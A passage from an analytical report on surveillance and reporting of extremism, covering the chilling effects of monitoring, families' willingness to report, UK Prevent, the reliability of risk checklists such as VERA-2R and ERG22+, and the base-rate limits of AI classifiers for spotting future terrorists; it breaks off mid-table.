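In January 2026 the Massachusetts judge declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The judge's order also imposed a "sanction" that, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, would have let members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. (The institute's lawyers represent the associations.) The government appealed, and in April the appeals court suspended the sanction, but not the rest of the order, while it considers the case.

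The government argues that the professors' fears are subjective and unreasonable, since it never took action against any of them. The associations reply that a threat can silence people without being carried out. The professors said they would go back to protesting and writing if the policy ended, so whether they do could help test whether the policy silenced them. But the associations argue in the AAUP brief that the order setting aside the policy probably won't end the chill on its own, because the government denies the policy ever existed. If the professors stay silent, it could be because they still believe the threat exists.

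The government filed its last brief on 29 October 2026, and the appeals court has not yet set a date for argument. A second federal judge, Noël Wise, has also ruled against policies of deporting foreign students for their speech (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

### Watching, reporting and unclear rules

A person might keep quiet because someone is watching, because the watcher might report them, or because they don't know what counts as going too far. Most of the evidence doesn't separate these reasons, but it allows some comparisons.

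The Snowden studies come closest to isolating the effect of knowing about surveillance from the fear of its consequences. Ordinary Google users had little reason to expect a visit from the police, and few knew anyone who had got into trouble over a search. Merely learning about the surveillance seems to have been enough to deter some people, but the effect on searches was small and may have faded quickly. However, the searches that fell most were ones that might cause trouble with the government, so people were probably imagining consequences too.

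In the visa case the consequences were real, and the people affected changed far more of their lives. The law hadn't changed, but according to the Young ruling, the government had used its power to deport people on foreign policy grounds only a handful of times before 2025, and there was no evidence that it had ever used it against speech inside the country. The professors had long known that their writing was public, and they carried on until the arrests. This suggests that what happens to people after a flag matters much more than the monitoring itself, although three professors threatened with deportation are hardly comparable to millions of people using Google.

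Uncertainty about the rule probably made self-censorship worse. The official who decided on visas had no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, and worked it out for himself. At trial he treated calling Israel an "apartheid state" as a possible ground for deportation. When an official improvises like this, a professor can't know what is safe to say, so the cautious choice is to avoid the whole subject. That may be why Al-Ali gave up research as well as protests.

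The girl in Leo's class faces a milder version of this. The government's definition of extremism leaves much to judgement, and most people referred to Prevent never learn of it, so she can't work out what would get her referred by watching what happens to others. But a teacher can tell her that a question about Hamas is fine, and the staff Busher and colleagues studied were trying to send that message. She can't get the same reassurance from software that monitors her laptop unless the school explains what triggers an alert and who reads it.

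An experiment could separate the three causes. A researcher would tell some students that software scans their messages, tell others that it also passes names to the police, and give half of each group a plain list of what it flags. If the students with the list wrote as freely as unmonitored students, a school could reverse much of the self-censorship by publishing its rules. If they didn't, the school would have to change who receives the alerts or monitor fewer students.

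## Surveys and field studies on willingness to report concerns

A girl who fears being reported may stop asking questions at school. Her friends and relatives, who are often the first to know if something is wrong, may keep their worries about her to themselves. Rudakubana's parents kept quiet in the week before the Southport attack. If screening makes families less willing to talk to the police, it could prevent more warnings than it produces.

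### What other people know before an attack

Researchers call it "leakage" when a would-be attacker reveals extreme views or violent plans to someone else, deliberately or not. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. In 79% of the cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology, and in 64%, family or friends knew the person intended to do something. In 58%, somebody knew details of the preparations.

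At face value, this means that relatives or friends could have warned the police about nearly two in three lone attackers. Figures from RUSI (2016), a London defence think tank, are much less hopeful. It found leakage in 46% of its cases, and friends or family received 45% of the leakage from religiously inspired attackers but only 18% of that from right-wing ones. So roughly one in five religiously inspired attackers and one in twelve right-wing attackers leaked to friends or family. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a mother can know about a plan that her son never told her about. But if RUSI's figures are nearer the truth, the family of a boy like Leo, who has picked up a racist conspiracy theory, would probably hear nothing of any plan.

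Both studies also rely on hindsight. A remark that sounds like a confession after an attack may have sounded like boasting a month earlier. Knowing somebody with extreme views is also common. In *The Base Rate Study*, which compared lone attackers with a sample of the general population, 22.6% of the general population sample knew of someone else's extremist ideology. If they all reported it to the police, nearly all the reports would be about people who will never attack anyone. Knowledge of a plan to attack must be far rarer, and a report of one is much more useful.

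People also seem to reveal different things in different settings. In court records of 31 American cases inspired by the Islamic State group, plotters tended to express support for the group in writing, online, to the general public. They more often shared their intentions and the details of an attack by word of mouth, with people they believed were sympathizers. Software that reads public posts would therefore find many expressions of support but far fewer statements of intent.

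In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) examined how police had found out about plots. They identified 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. The first clue came from the public in 20 of the foiled plots, from federal law enforcement in 20, from state or local police in 15 and from intelligence agencies in 13. Internet monitoring produced three of these clues.

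The researchers used public sources, so they probably undercounted plots that intelligence agencies stopped quietly. The figure for internet monitoring is also very old, and software can now read far more text and interpret it far better. The count of 20 tips from the public is probably less outdated, because people still confide in each other. Strom and colleagues advised police to avoid tactics such as religious profiling, which could alienate the people in or near radical movements who might hear about a plot.

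### Does fairness make people more willing to help?

There are two main theories of why people help the police. The first is that they weigh costs and benefits, so they should report more when they think the threat is serious and the police are good at dealing with it. The second emphasizes procedural justice, people's sense that an authority treats them fairly. This covers how officials make decisions (whether they listen first, stick to the facts and apply the rules consistently) and how they treat people (whether they show respect and consider their needs). People who feel fairly treated should come to see the police as legitimate, which means trusting them and feeling obliged to obey them, and should then cooperate even when they gain nothing by it.

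Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, tested the two theories with a telephone survey of a random sample of 300 Muslims in New York City between March and June 2009. Interviewers asked how fairly the police dealt with terrorism in the respondent's community, how often the government considered the community's views before making policy, how serious the risk of an attack was and how likely police were to catch someone planning one. They also described eight situations and asked how likely the respondent would be to tell the police about each.

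Most respondents said they would report most of the behaviors in the survey. 96% would report overhearing someone discuss helping to plant explosives, and 86% would report someone for visiting websites with material supporting al-Qaeda. But 68% would also report someone for reading religious literature they considered extremist, and 48% would report someone for leaving a mosque without an explanation. Nearly all reports about someone leaving a mosque would be false positives. The survey counts every yes as cooperation, so a community that reported everyone would receive the highest possible score.

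The table shows how well various attitudes predicted two kinds of cooperation, after allowing for the others. Zero means no link.

| Attitude | Willing to help police generally | Willing to report threats |
|---|---|---|
| Police act fairly in practice | 0.27 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Government listens before making policy | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Identifies with America | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.28 |
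| Prefers order to freedom | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Thinks society discriminates against Muslims | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Thinks there is a serious risk of attack | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Thinks police are effective | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

The first theory fits these findings poorly, because how seriously people took the threat made almost no difference to whether they would help. Only 34% thought there was a serious risk of a major attack at the time. People who took the threat seriously were more forgiving of police searches and surveillance, but not of harassment.

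Fairness is a better predictor, although the results in the table support it less strongly than the paper's summary, which calls it the primary factor. Identifying with America and preferring order both predicted willingness to report more strongly. The only fairness measure with a clear link to reporting was whether the government had listened to the community before making policy, not how the police then behaved. However, in a second analysis that traced indirect effects, Tyler and colleagues did find a link between police behaviour and reporting. The effect of feeling that the government listens is also modest, since a person one standard deviation above average on that measure would score about an eighth of a point higher on the four-point scale of willingness to report.

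It is hard to know what causes what, because each person answered all the questions in a single interview. Somebody who already likes the police will probably call them fair and also offer to help them. People may also have exaggerated their willingness to help. A stranger had phoned to ask whether they would report supporters of al-Qaeda, and 51% of the sample believed that police at least sometimes listened to the phone calls or read the emails of people in their community.

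The same researchers ran a similar survey in London a year later. *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer, 2011) reports telephone interviews with a random sample of 300 Muslims in February and March 2010. Again, perceived fairness predicted both kinds of cooperation better than the perceived threat or the effectiveness of the police. But in London, cooperation was not linked to seeing the police as legitimate, which the theory treats as the step between fairness and cooperation. Fairness may therefore work more directly than the theory says, though the practical advice for police is the same either way.

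Evidence from Australia is similar. *Promoting Muslims' cooperation with police in counter-terrorism* (2017) used a larger survey of 800 Muslims and found that those who considered the police fair were more willing to cooperate in two ways. In *Police and Community Cooperation in Counterterrorism*, Cherney and Murphy (2016) looked at the feeling of being "targeted", by which they mean a shared perception among Muslims that counter-terrorism policy and public debate single them out as a risk because of their faith. A person can have this feeling without ever meeting a police officer. If it reduces cooperation, officers can't repair the damage done by a policy just by being polite to the people they visit.

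Surveys in three countries found similar results, so the link between fairness and cooperation is unlikely to be a fluke. Because all three relied on what people say, it is still uncertain whether fairness causes cooperation.

### Reporting someone you love

Telling an interviewer that you would report a stranger is easier than reporting your own brother. The most useful British evidence on this is *Community Reporting Thresholds*, a study by Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues for CREST, a research centre on security threats. They interviewed 48 people from Muslim and marginalized white British communities and 18 professionals, mostly in West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. They presented scenarios in which a partner, relative or close friend seemed to be getting involved in violent extremism, and asked interviewees what they would do.

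Suppose Leo's older sister finds messages in which he says he would like to copy the mass shooter he admires. If she is like most people in the study, she will first try to talk him out of it herself, or ask an uncle or a family friend to try. She will go to the police only when she decides things have become serious enough, which she will find hard to judge. She will act mainly out of concern for Leo, even if reporting him ruins their relationship.

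She will also want to talk to a local officer face to face, not a counter-terrorism specialist. She could see how the officer reacts to the first thing she says before deciding whether to say the rest, and she could ask what will happen to Leo and to her. People in the study mostly thought the national anti-terrorism hotline was suitable only for emergencies, and many didn't trust the internet to keep a report confidential. Most wanted to hear what came of their report.

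The professionals knew that families found reporting painful and that many people did not trust Prevent or the police. But they underestimated how much people wanted to report in person and to get support and news afterwards. They were more worried that sharing information could compromise confidentiality or an investigation. That is a real problem, but a sister who hears nothing for months is also likely to tell her friends.

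The study can't show how many families would keep quiet, because the researchers interviewed only 66 people and chose them for their relevance rather than at random. It built on an earlier Australian study with 33 participants, which also found that care for the other person was the main reason to report. Researchers have since studied the question in the United States, where Eisenman, Weine and colleagues interviewed 123 people for *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence*, and in Canada, where Thompson, Grossman and Thomas wrote *Needs, Rights and Systems* (2024). CNA's *Empowering Bystanders To Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) lists fear of retaliation, distrust of the authorities and confusion about how to report among the barriers found in Australia, Britain and the United States. Confusion should be the easiest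 of these to fix.

Leo may listen to his sister when he wouldn't listen to a police officer, and if he was only trying to shock people, talking to him first spares him a police record. But if he is serious, it warns him that somebody knows. A service that let her ask for advice without giving his name would help in both cases. The Australian research led to a similar service, Step Together, which offers telephone and online support in New South Wales.

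#### What families are told

Leo's sister would also want to know how reporting him might affect the rest of the family. Rights & Security International's *Home Office and police mislead friends and family* criticises two documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. One is a factsheet that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police wrote for friends and relatives of people referred to Prevent. The other is a police policy on people referred more than once, which states that police "run adequate checks against a referral Subject's close family and co-habitants".

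The group objects to the factsheet's description of Prevent as voluntary, which is an old dispute, and to its statement to relatives that some opinions or beliefs are against the law. The group is right that holding a belief is not a crime in Britain, although expressing support for a banned terrorist organization can be. A frightened parent might well conclude from the factsheet that her son could be prosecuted for what he thinks.

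The checks matter more for cooperation. Rights & Security International calls them surveillance, which is too strong a word for the policy, because looking people up on a police database is different from watching them. Police also have an obvious reason to find out who else lives in the house. But Leo's sister may feel deceived if she discovers later that her report led police to look into her and her parents. If officers tell her beforehand, she may decide not to report him. The interviews suggest that officers should tell her anyway, since people want to know the consequences of reporting, and a family that finds out by accident is unlikely to report again.

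### When secret surveillance comes out

Two police programmes became notorious after the people under surveillance found out. The programmes are better evidence that surveillance angered people than that it made them report fewer concerns, though critics often cite them to argue that surveillance destroys cooperation.

In 2010, residents of two areas of Birmingham with large Muslim populations found that police had installed a network of cameras, some of them hidden, around their neighborhoods under a scheme called Project Champion. Officials had presented it as a measure against ordinary crime, but the money came from a counter-terrorism fund. After protests, the police put bags over the cameras and later took them down. An outside review criticized the police for failing to consult residents or be open with them.

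This is close to a worst case for the kind of fairness that best predicted reporting in New York, because the authorities didn't ask for residents' views and misled them about the cameras' purpose. The police had to give up the cameras and lost a good deal of goodwill. It is much harder to establish whether they also received fewer tips. That would require comparing reports about extremism from these neighbourhoods before and after the discovery with reports from similar places elsewhere. A few neighbourhoods may produce only a handful of such reports a year, so a fall from six to three could easily be chance.

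In the second programme, a New York police unit secretly gathered information on mosques, businesses and other places where Muslims met. News reports exposed it in 2011. CLEAR's *Mapping Muslims* describes the surveillance from the point of view of the people affected. CLEAR gives free legal help to communities affected by counter-terrorism policies, so its evidence has the same limits as the British campaigners' collections.

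Tyler and colleagues surveyed the city's Muslims two years before the exposure and found that 53% already believed that police at least sometimes placed informants in mosques or community organizations, and 50% believed that police monitored them electronically. Belief in secret surveillance had no clear direct link with willingness to report threats, and little connection with how fair people thought the police were. Public searches and harassment did more damage to the police's reputation. About a fifth of the sample had changed how often they attended group prayers because of concerns about law enforcement, but people who had altered their religious habits were not noticeably less willing to report a threat.

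These results should make critics more cautious, but they aren't conclusive. Suspecting that there are informants somewhere in the city is different from reading the name of your own mosque in a leaked police file. People who thought the police did more secret surveillance were also somewhat more likely to feel that society treated Muslims unfairly, and people who felt that way were less willing to report. Asking a similar sample the same questions in 2012 would have measured directly how much exposing the surveillance reduced willingness to report.

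In 2014, the police department announced that it would disband the unit. The principal investigator of a national survey of Muslim Americans welcomed the decision in Good Authority's *Why the NYPD's decision to drop a unit that spies on Muslims*, which argues that ending the surveillance could help counter-terrorism because Muslim Americans have been a major source of information for law enforcement since 2001. If so, they supplied some of that information while the unit was spying on them, although most didn't know for certain that it was.

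### The case that Prevent is not toxic

The best evidence that British Muslims have not turned against Prevent, as the surveys so far might suggest, is *Listening to British Muslims on policing, extremism and Prevent* (Clements, Forman and Roberts, 2020), a report by the consultancy Crest Advisory, which is unconnected to the CREST research centre. The researchers held focus groups in eight towns and cities and commissioned a poll. Savanta ComRes interviewed 1,000 British Muslims and 1,000 adults from the general population online in autumn 2019 (*Crest Advisory, British Muslim Attitudes to Policing and Extremism*, 2020).

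| | British Muslims | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Prevent | 44% | 32% |
| Supported it once it was explained | 80% | 85% |
| Would refer someone they knew | 66% | 63% |
| Trust the police | 64% | 71% |
| Trust the police on extremism and terrorism | 64% | 78% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most British Muslims distrust Prevent, since most of them hadn't heard of it. They were also slightly more willing than other people to refer someone. When told that Prevent focuses on Muslims because most of the terrorist threat came from Islamist extremism, 74% still supported that approach and only 13% opposed it.

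The same results show signs of unease. Of the 80% who supported Prevent, 33 percentage points were people with reservations, as was slightly more than half of the support for focusing on Muslims. Only 34% of British Muslims thought the police and security services should be involved in preventing extremism, compared with 50% of the general population. Arab News' *Survey on UK counterterror program called into question* (2020) reported that human rights experts disputed the survey's method.

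More fundamentally, most respondents were judging a description they had just read. Clements and colleagues say it was neutral, and it may have been, but people might have been less keen if it had also mentioned years of police records and checks on relatives. A sample of 1,000 will also include very few people who have been through a referral or seen a relative go through one. The poll is a good guide to the opinions of the majority with no experience of Prevent, while campaigners mostly hear from the minority who have had a bad experience, so the poll and the campaigners' accounts can both be accurate for the people they cover.

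### What people do

Families make hardly any referrals to Prevent, even though two-thirds of people say they would refer someone. In the Home Office figures, friends, relatives and other members of the community supplied only about 3% of adopted cases.

The people polled may still have answered honestly. Most of them will never know anyone who is being drawn into terrorism. More than half had not heard of Prevent, so many wouldn't know where to report a concern. Others may tell a teacher or a local police officer, who then makes the referral, so a mother's concern is counted as a report from the school. The figure is therefore a minimum for how much families contribute.

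In the year of the Southport attack, referrals from friends and family fell slightly even though total referrals rose sharply. News about an attacker whom everyone had failed to stop seems to have affected professionals much more than relatives. Teachers had new instructions and reason to fear blame, while parents who read the same coverage had mainly learned how terrible the consequences could be. This is only one year of data, and few referrals come from families, so any conclusion should be tentative.

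Tyler and colleagues defend the use of stated willingness on the grounds that intentions correlate with later behaviour, and that earlier findings about fairness held up when researchers checked them against police records or observers' reports. This is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but those studies weren't about turning in a relative for terrorism, a much harder decision that people face perhaps once in a lifetime. Researchers could learn more by asking families who have faced it, including the families of convicted terrorists, when they first became worried, whom they told and what stopped them from going further. Their memories would be imperfect, but they would be describing a decision that had real consequences for them.

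### When software is watching too

None of these surveys or interview studies measured how AI screening affects people's willingness to report, and most were done before it was common. Their findings suggest several effects, some of which would make people more willing to report and others less.

Leo's sister might be less likely to report her concerns because she assumes a program has already seen his messages and somebody is dealing with it. She might also say nothing because she now thinks of the police as people who read everyone's messages. Or screening might make things easier for her, since she would no longer have to choose between betraying her brother and risking other people's lives. If a flag brought a sympathetic local officer to the door, she might tell the officer things she would never have rung a hotline to say.

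The New York results suggest that secret scanning might do little damage to cooperation as long as people don't notice it, and that visible mistakes, such as police questioning the wrong teenager, would do more. Consulting people before introducing it also seems to matter. A school that explains its software to parents and asks for their views should get more cooperation than one whose parents read about it in the newspaper. But these are extrapolations from a survey about informants and searches, and software might bother people more or less than an informant does.

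A reasonable test would compare schools that introduce monitoring software at different times. Researchers could count how often pupils and parents bring concerns to staff before and after a school adopts the software, and compare the change with schools that don't have it yet. These conversations are far more common than Prevent referrals, so a drop would be easier to detect. They would also need to look at what the concerns were about, because losing ten vague suspicions matters less than losing one report of a boy with a knife.

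Even a small drop in public reporting could matter. In the plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came from internet monitoring three times and from the public 20 times. If better software had doubled the clues from monitoring but deterred 15% of the people who came forward, the police would have learned of the same number of plots and would also have had to investigate the software's false positives.

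## Tests of risk checklists and AI classifiers

The imaginary program in the earlier examples had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A fair test of real software compares it with the trained professionals who already assess suspected extremists, most of whom work from a checklist.

### How the checklists work

Most checklists for violent extremism rely on "structured professional judgement", in which an assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then judges how serious the overall risk is. The alternative is an actuarial scale, in which a formula turns the ratings into a score.

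The VERA-2R, which Australian authorities use in prisons and in the community, has 34 factors. They cover a person's beliefs, social contacts and intentions, history and abilities, motives, and protective influences such as a family that opposes violence. Belton and Cherney (2024) explain in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* that the assessor rates each factor low, moderate or high, leaves out any she has no information on, and gives an overall rating without adding up points. She also marks 11 background items, including autism, as present or absent.

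If someone assessed Leo this way, his conspiracy theory would raise his ratings for beliefs, but his ratings for choosing a target and planning an attack would stay low. The assessor would have to decide how to weigh the belief ratings against the others.

Prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used the ERG22+ since 2011. Its 22 factors cover engagement (involvement with a group or cause), intent and capability, and assessors can add others relevant to a particular case. The TRAP-18, designed to assess people who act alone, lists ten long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack. Assessors mark each item as present or absent. Germany's RADAR-iTE is closer to an actuarial scale. Police officers answer set questions about a known Islamist, and a rule converts their answers into a risk level.

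### Whether assessors agree

If two assessors rate the same file differently, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest summary of the evidence and covers 20 studies of six tools up to the end of 2021. When researchers did the rating, agreement between raters was good, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.93.

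Ordinary users of the ERG22+ agreed with one another much less than researchers did. In *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)* (Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues, 2019), two experienced researchers rated 50 cases and reached a kappa of 0.93, but 33 trained practitioners rated two cases and reached only 0.47 on the first and 0.59 on the second. On the first case, experienced practitioners scored 0.55 and the rest 0.29. Two cases are very few, and eight practitioners who tried a 13-item German scale agreed much better, at 0.80. Still, high agreement among researchers doesn't guarantee that a tool will be used as consistently in prisons.

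Belton and Cherney each used the VERA-2R to rate the same 50 Australian extremists, and their agreement averaged 0.86 on a similar measure. They agreed least (0.45) on "susceptibility to influence, control or indoctrination", a factor close to the legal test for sending someone to a Channel panel. A Dutch study of convicted terrorists, *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), also found good agreement overall but low reliability for six factors.

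### Whether checklists predict violence

Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong about who is dangerous. Belton and Cherney therefore compared their overall risk ratings with what the 50 extremists had done. They counted people who had only planned violence as violent. They had rated 57% of the 37 violent extremists as high risk and 69% of the 13 non-violent ones as low or moderate risk.

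They also report that 84% of the people they rated high risk were violent. But 74% of the whole sample was violent, so rating everyone high risk would have done almost as well. If one violent and one non-violent person were picked at random, the ratings would rank the violent person as higher risk 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with only 50 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

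The assessors even had the advantage of working from files describing what these people had done. But the test was also unusually hard in one way, because the non-violent group were extremists too, including people who had financed terrorist organizations. They are harder to tell apart from attackers than Leo's classmates are.

Still, if the VERA-2R did equally well on the 10,000 reported people in the earlier example, 50 of whom were future attackers, it would flag about 29 attackers and 3,100 others. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, so software could do better without being very accurate.

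The TRAP-18 has much better results. Across four studies with 238 people in total, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between the number of items present and whether the person had committed extremist violence. The reviewers are suspicious of this figure. It is well above those for established tools that predict ordinary violence or sexual reoffending, and those tools have far more research behind them.

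The four results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a study of 44 homeless people with severe mental illness, only two of whom had committed extremist violence. Most TRAP-18 studies also relied on public sources such as news reports, which may include a lot about a killer's grievances but very little about those of someone who never attacked. One team found that public information left half of the items unscored in a typical case. The scorers also usually knew whether the person had committed violence.

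None of the 20 studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. Such studies are hard to run because violence is rare, governments restrict access to the files, and it would be unethical to leave a person rated high-risk alone to test the rating.

Even a very large study would record few attacks. Suppose researchers followed 10,000 people, five of whom carried out attacks, and the checklist had rated four of those five as high risk. The best estimate of its sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. False positives are easier to count, but the reviewers found no direct evidence on them either. No published validation study of RADAR-iTE met their criteria.

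The reviewers conclude that nobody should base an important security decision on these tools alone, but that the tools are useful lists of things to consider. That seems right, since a checklist might remind a busy officer to ask for Rudakubana's search history even if it couldn't predict what he would do.

### The argument over ERG22+

Critics of Prevent have attacked both the research behind the ERG22+ and its use outside prisons. Lloyd and Dean (2015), who developed the tool, write in *The development of structured guidelines* that they drew its factors from work with offenders, government-commissioned research and the wider literature. According to *An Examination of the Structural Properties of the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+)*, this evidence consisted of a small number of case studies and the limited research available at the time.

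Prevent Watch's *The 'Science' of Pre-Crime* cites a report in which CAGE, another campaign group, stresses that the government's own study reserved the tool for trained professionals. It also quotes the warning, from a 2021 European Commission study of such tools in prisons, that "mathematical prediction is not possible". Prevent Watch (2023) mainly objects that indicators developed for convicted extremists became part of Prevent training, and that people then applied them to children who had committed no offence.

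The Ministry of Justice's *Extremism Risk Guidance 22+* states that the tool is for people with extremism-related convictions. It adds that the ministry's earlier studies found the tool broadly measures what it should and that different assessors use it consistently. The claim about consistency is hard to reconcile with kappas of 0.47 and 0.59. The claim about what the tool measures is also questionable, because when researchers analysed the ratings of 171 Islamist offenders, the factors clustered into five or seven groups, depending on the method, and neither set matched the tool's categories of engagement, intent and capability.

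The weaker of the campaigners' two objections is that the early evidence was thin, because any new tool for a rare crime has to start from a few cases. Research has also grown since then. *Factors in terrorist risk assessment* identified 339 documents from 2012 to 2020 on at least one of the factors, although these documents don't necessarily support the factors they cover.

Their objection to using the factors on children is much stronger. Lloyd and Dean themselves wrote that the tool had informed work in the "pre-criminal space", meaning work with people who have committed no crime. But all the studies in the 2025 review were of adults, and the largest group referred to Prevent is 11- to 15-year-olds. The reviewers also found no eligible validation study of the Vulnerability Assessment Framework, the form Channel used before the current one.

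### An early claim for software

In February 2018, the Home Office announced a program that it said could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda videos with 99.995% accuracy. If the second figure is the specificity, the program would wrongly flag 50 out of every million harmless videos.

If one upload in 10,000 is propaganda, the program would correctly flag 94 videos per million and wrongly flag 50, so about 65% of its flags would be right. If only one in a million is propaganda, about 2% would be right. If "accuracy" meant the share of all decisions that were correct, the claim would mean almost nothing, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate if one upload in 10,000 were propaganda.

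The program's task was also fairly easy, because one group's propaganda videos have much more in common than the people who might become terrorists do. Researchers have since tried the harder task of identifying those people.

### QinetiQ's test on famous quotations

*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that QinetiQ, a British defence company, built to analyse what people write online and warn when somebody seems to be heading towards terrorism. The work dates from around 2020, so the technology is about five years older than the paper.

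The team first collected 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection of quotations. The speakers were terrorists, extremists, British and European politicians, and Muslim campaigners against violence. Three members of the team read each quotation without the speaker's name and labelled it centrist, extremist or terrorist. The final labels were 681 centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist.

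A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder then turned each quotation into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. It was trained on large amounts of text to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so two calls for a massacre should get similar vectors even if they share no words.

The team then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. It finds the boundary on this map that best separates one category from another, and classifies each new quotation by which side it falls on.

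The researchers used tenfold cross-validation to test the classifier on quotations it had not seen. They divided the quotations into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

The classifier flagged 97% of the terrorist quotations and did not flag 95% of the others. In a separate test without the terrorist quotations, it flagged 81% of the extremist ones. When it had to sort quotations into all three categories at once, it labeled only 47% of the extremist quotations correctly and mislabeled 43% of them as terrorist.

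The 97% detection rate is based on 28 terrorist quotations, of which the classifier missed about one. It wrongly flagged 5% of the other 811, or around 41. So even in this collection, where one quotation in 30 was terrorist, only about 40% of the terrorist flags were correct.

#### Why the figures don't carry over

The politicians stood in for the general public, but their published remarks are mostly polished statements about policy, with few of the violent jokes, song lyrics and insults common in teenagers' messages. In a simpler version of the system that used only words and phrases, the terms most typical of centrist quotations concerned British politics, while those most typical of terrorist quotations referred to the Twin Towers and other targets. The vectors capture more than vocabulary, but a classifier can still score well on such a collection partly by detecting whether a quotation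 is about British politics or al-Qaeda.

The cross-validation also seems to have split the data by quotation rather than by speaker. If nine of Osama bin Laden's statements were in the training set and a tenth was in the test set, the classifier could benefit from recognizing his favourite subjects. Leaving all of a speaker's quotations out of training would show whether it can identify a terrorist whose statements were not in the training data. The team also reported results for the best of many settings it tried, which tends to overstate performance when data are scarce.

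The labels also don't show who was a terrorist. Labellers rated only a quarter of the terrorists' own quotations as terrorist, and rated more than a fifth as centrist. To address this, the system has a tracker that treats each statement as an imperfect measurement of the speaker's state of mind and combines many of them. The team demonstrated it on bin Laden. His early statements came out as extremist, and more came out as terrorist for a period after 2001. That change followed the September 11 attacks, so the demonstration gives no reason to think the tracker would have warned anyone in time.

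#### What the flags would be worth

If we generously assume that these figures apply to people, a system screening the 10 million users from the earlier example would find 97 of the 100 future attackers and wrongly flag about 500,000 other users. One flag in 5,200 would be correct, about a tenth of the rate needed to justify investigating flags under the invented costs used earlier. Lane and colleagues had to accept a false positive rate of 10% to catch every terrorist quotation, which would mean a million wrong flags in this example.

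Scoring each post separately would be even worse. With a 5% error rate and independent mistakes, 99% of harmless users who posted 100 times would be wrongly flagged at least once. In practice, mistakes cluster on particular people, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

### Measuring devotion to a group

A newer approach tries to measure a psychological trait, "identity fusion", instead of extremist content. People with this trait are so strongly aligned with a group, leader or cause that they can't properly separate it from themselves. Psychologists have linked fusion to willingness to fight and die for others. Wright, Lane and Shults (2026), in *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, tested a program that estimates fusion from text. Among other things, the program looks for signs that writers treat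 the group as family or describe the group and themselves in similar terms.

They compared the program's estimates with questionnaire scores for people who had written about a religious experience in Britain or Singapore. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.55, depending on how many short answers they excluded, in samples of 21 to 58 people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the program ranked people exactly as the questionnaire did. For 33 churchgoers interviewed in Singapore, the correlation was 0.37. This is a modest success. The program was tested on people unlike those it had learned from, which is a tougher test than QinetiQ's, and it did better than older methods.

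The link to violence is much weaker. Wright and colleagues ran the program on 18 texts by violent or extreme writers, including several mass shooters and Adolf Hitler, but not on comparable texts by peaceful people. They expected killers with a personal grievance to score lower than killers with an ideology, but the two groups scored about the same.

They nevertheless call fusion a valid way to shrink the "haystack" of online material that platforms search for a violent "needle". But devout churchgoers can be fused with their church, and football fans with their club. If one in ten of the 10 million users were highly fused, even a perfect test for fusion would leave a million people to search through.

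The program's developers also say that it improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240%. They compared it with a method that, by their own account, did no better than chance without manual filtering, so the percentage is little evidence of how well the program works. Two of the three researchers co-founded CulturePulse, the company that funded the study, and the third is an intern there.

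### Predicting who joins an incel forum

Some studies try to predict a later event. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to predict who would become active in a forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. It compared what 195 of the users who joined had posted beforehand with the posts of 293,098 people who posted in some of the same places but never joined. Its program used features such as hostile language, incel slang and the tone of the conversations people took part in.

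The best version found 89% of the future members, and 91% of its flags were correct. But the researchers had trained and tested it on samples with as many future members as people who didn't join. Those results imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the people who didn't join. Applied to everybody in the data, it would flag around 173 future members and 25,000 others, so only about 0.7% of its flags would be correct.

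Balancing the samples is a normal way to train a classifier when one group is tiny, but the reported precision then doesn't predict how precise the program would be on a real platform.

The test is still better than most because the posts came before the outcome. But joining the forum was lawful, and most members of such forums never attack anyone. Some of the 195 may also have read incel forums for months before their first post. If so, the program was detecting an interest they already had.

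### Language models on a random sample of the web

Large language models offer the best evidence that software is improving. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, gave four of them 200,000 random documents from a collection used to train AI, most of it web text. The models had to say whether each document met a definition of extremism. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then checked everything they flagged. These are the results for the British government's definition:

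| Model | Documents flagged | Confirmed by the checker | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
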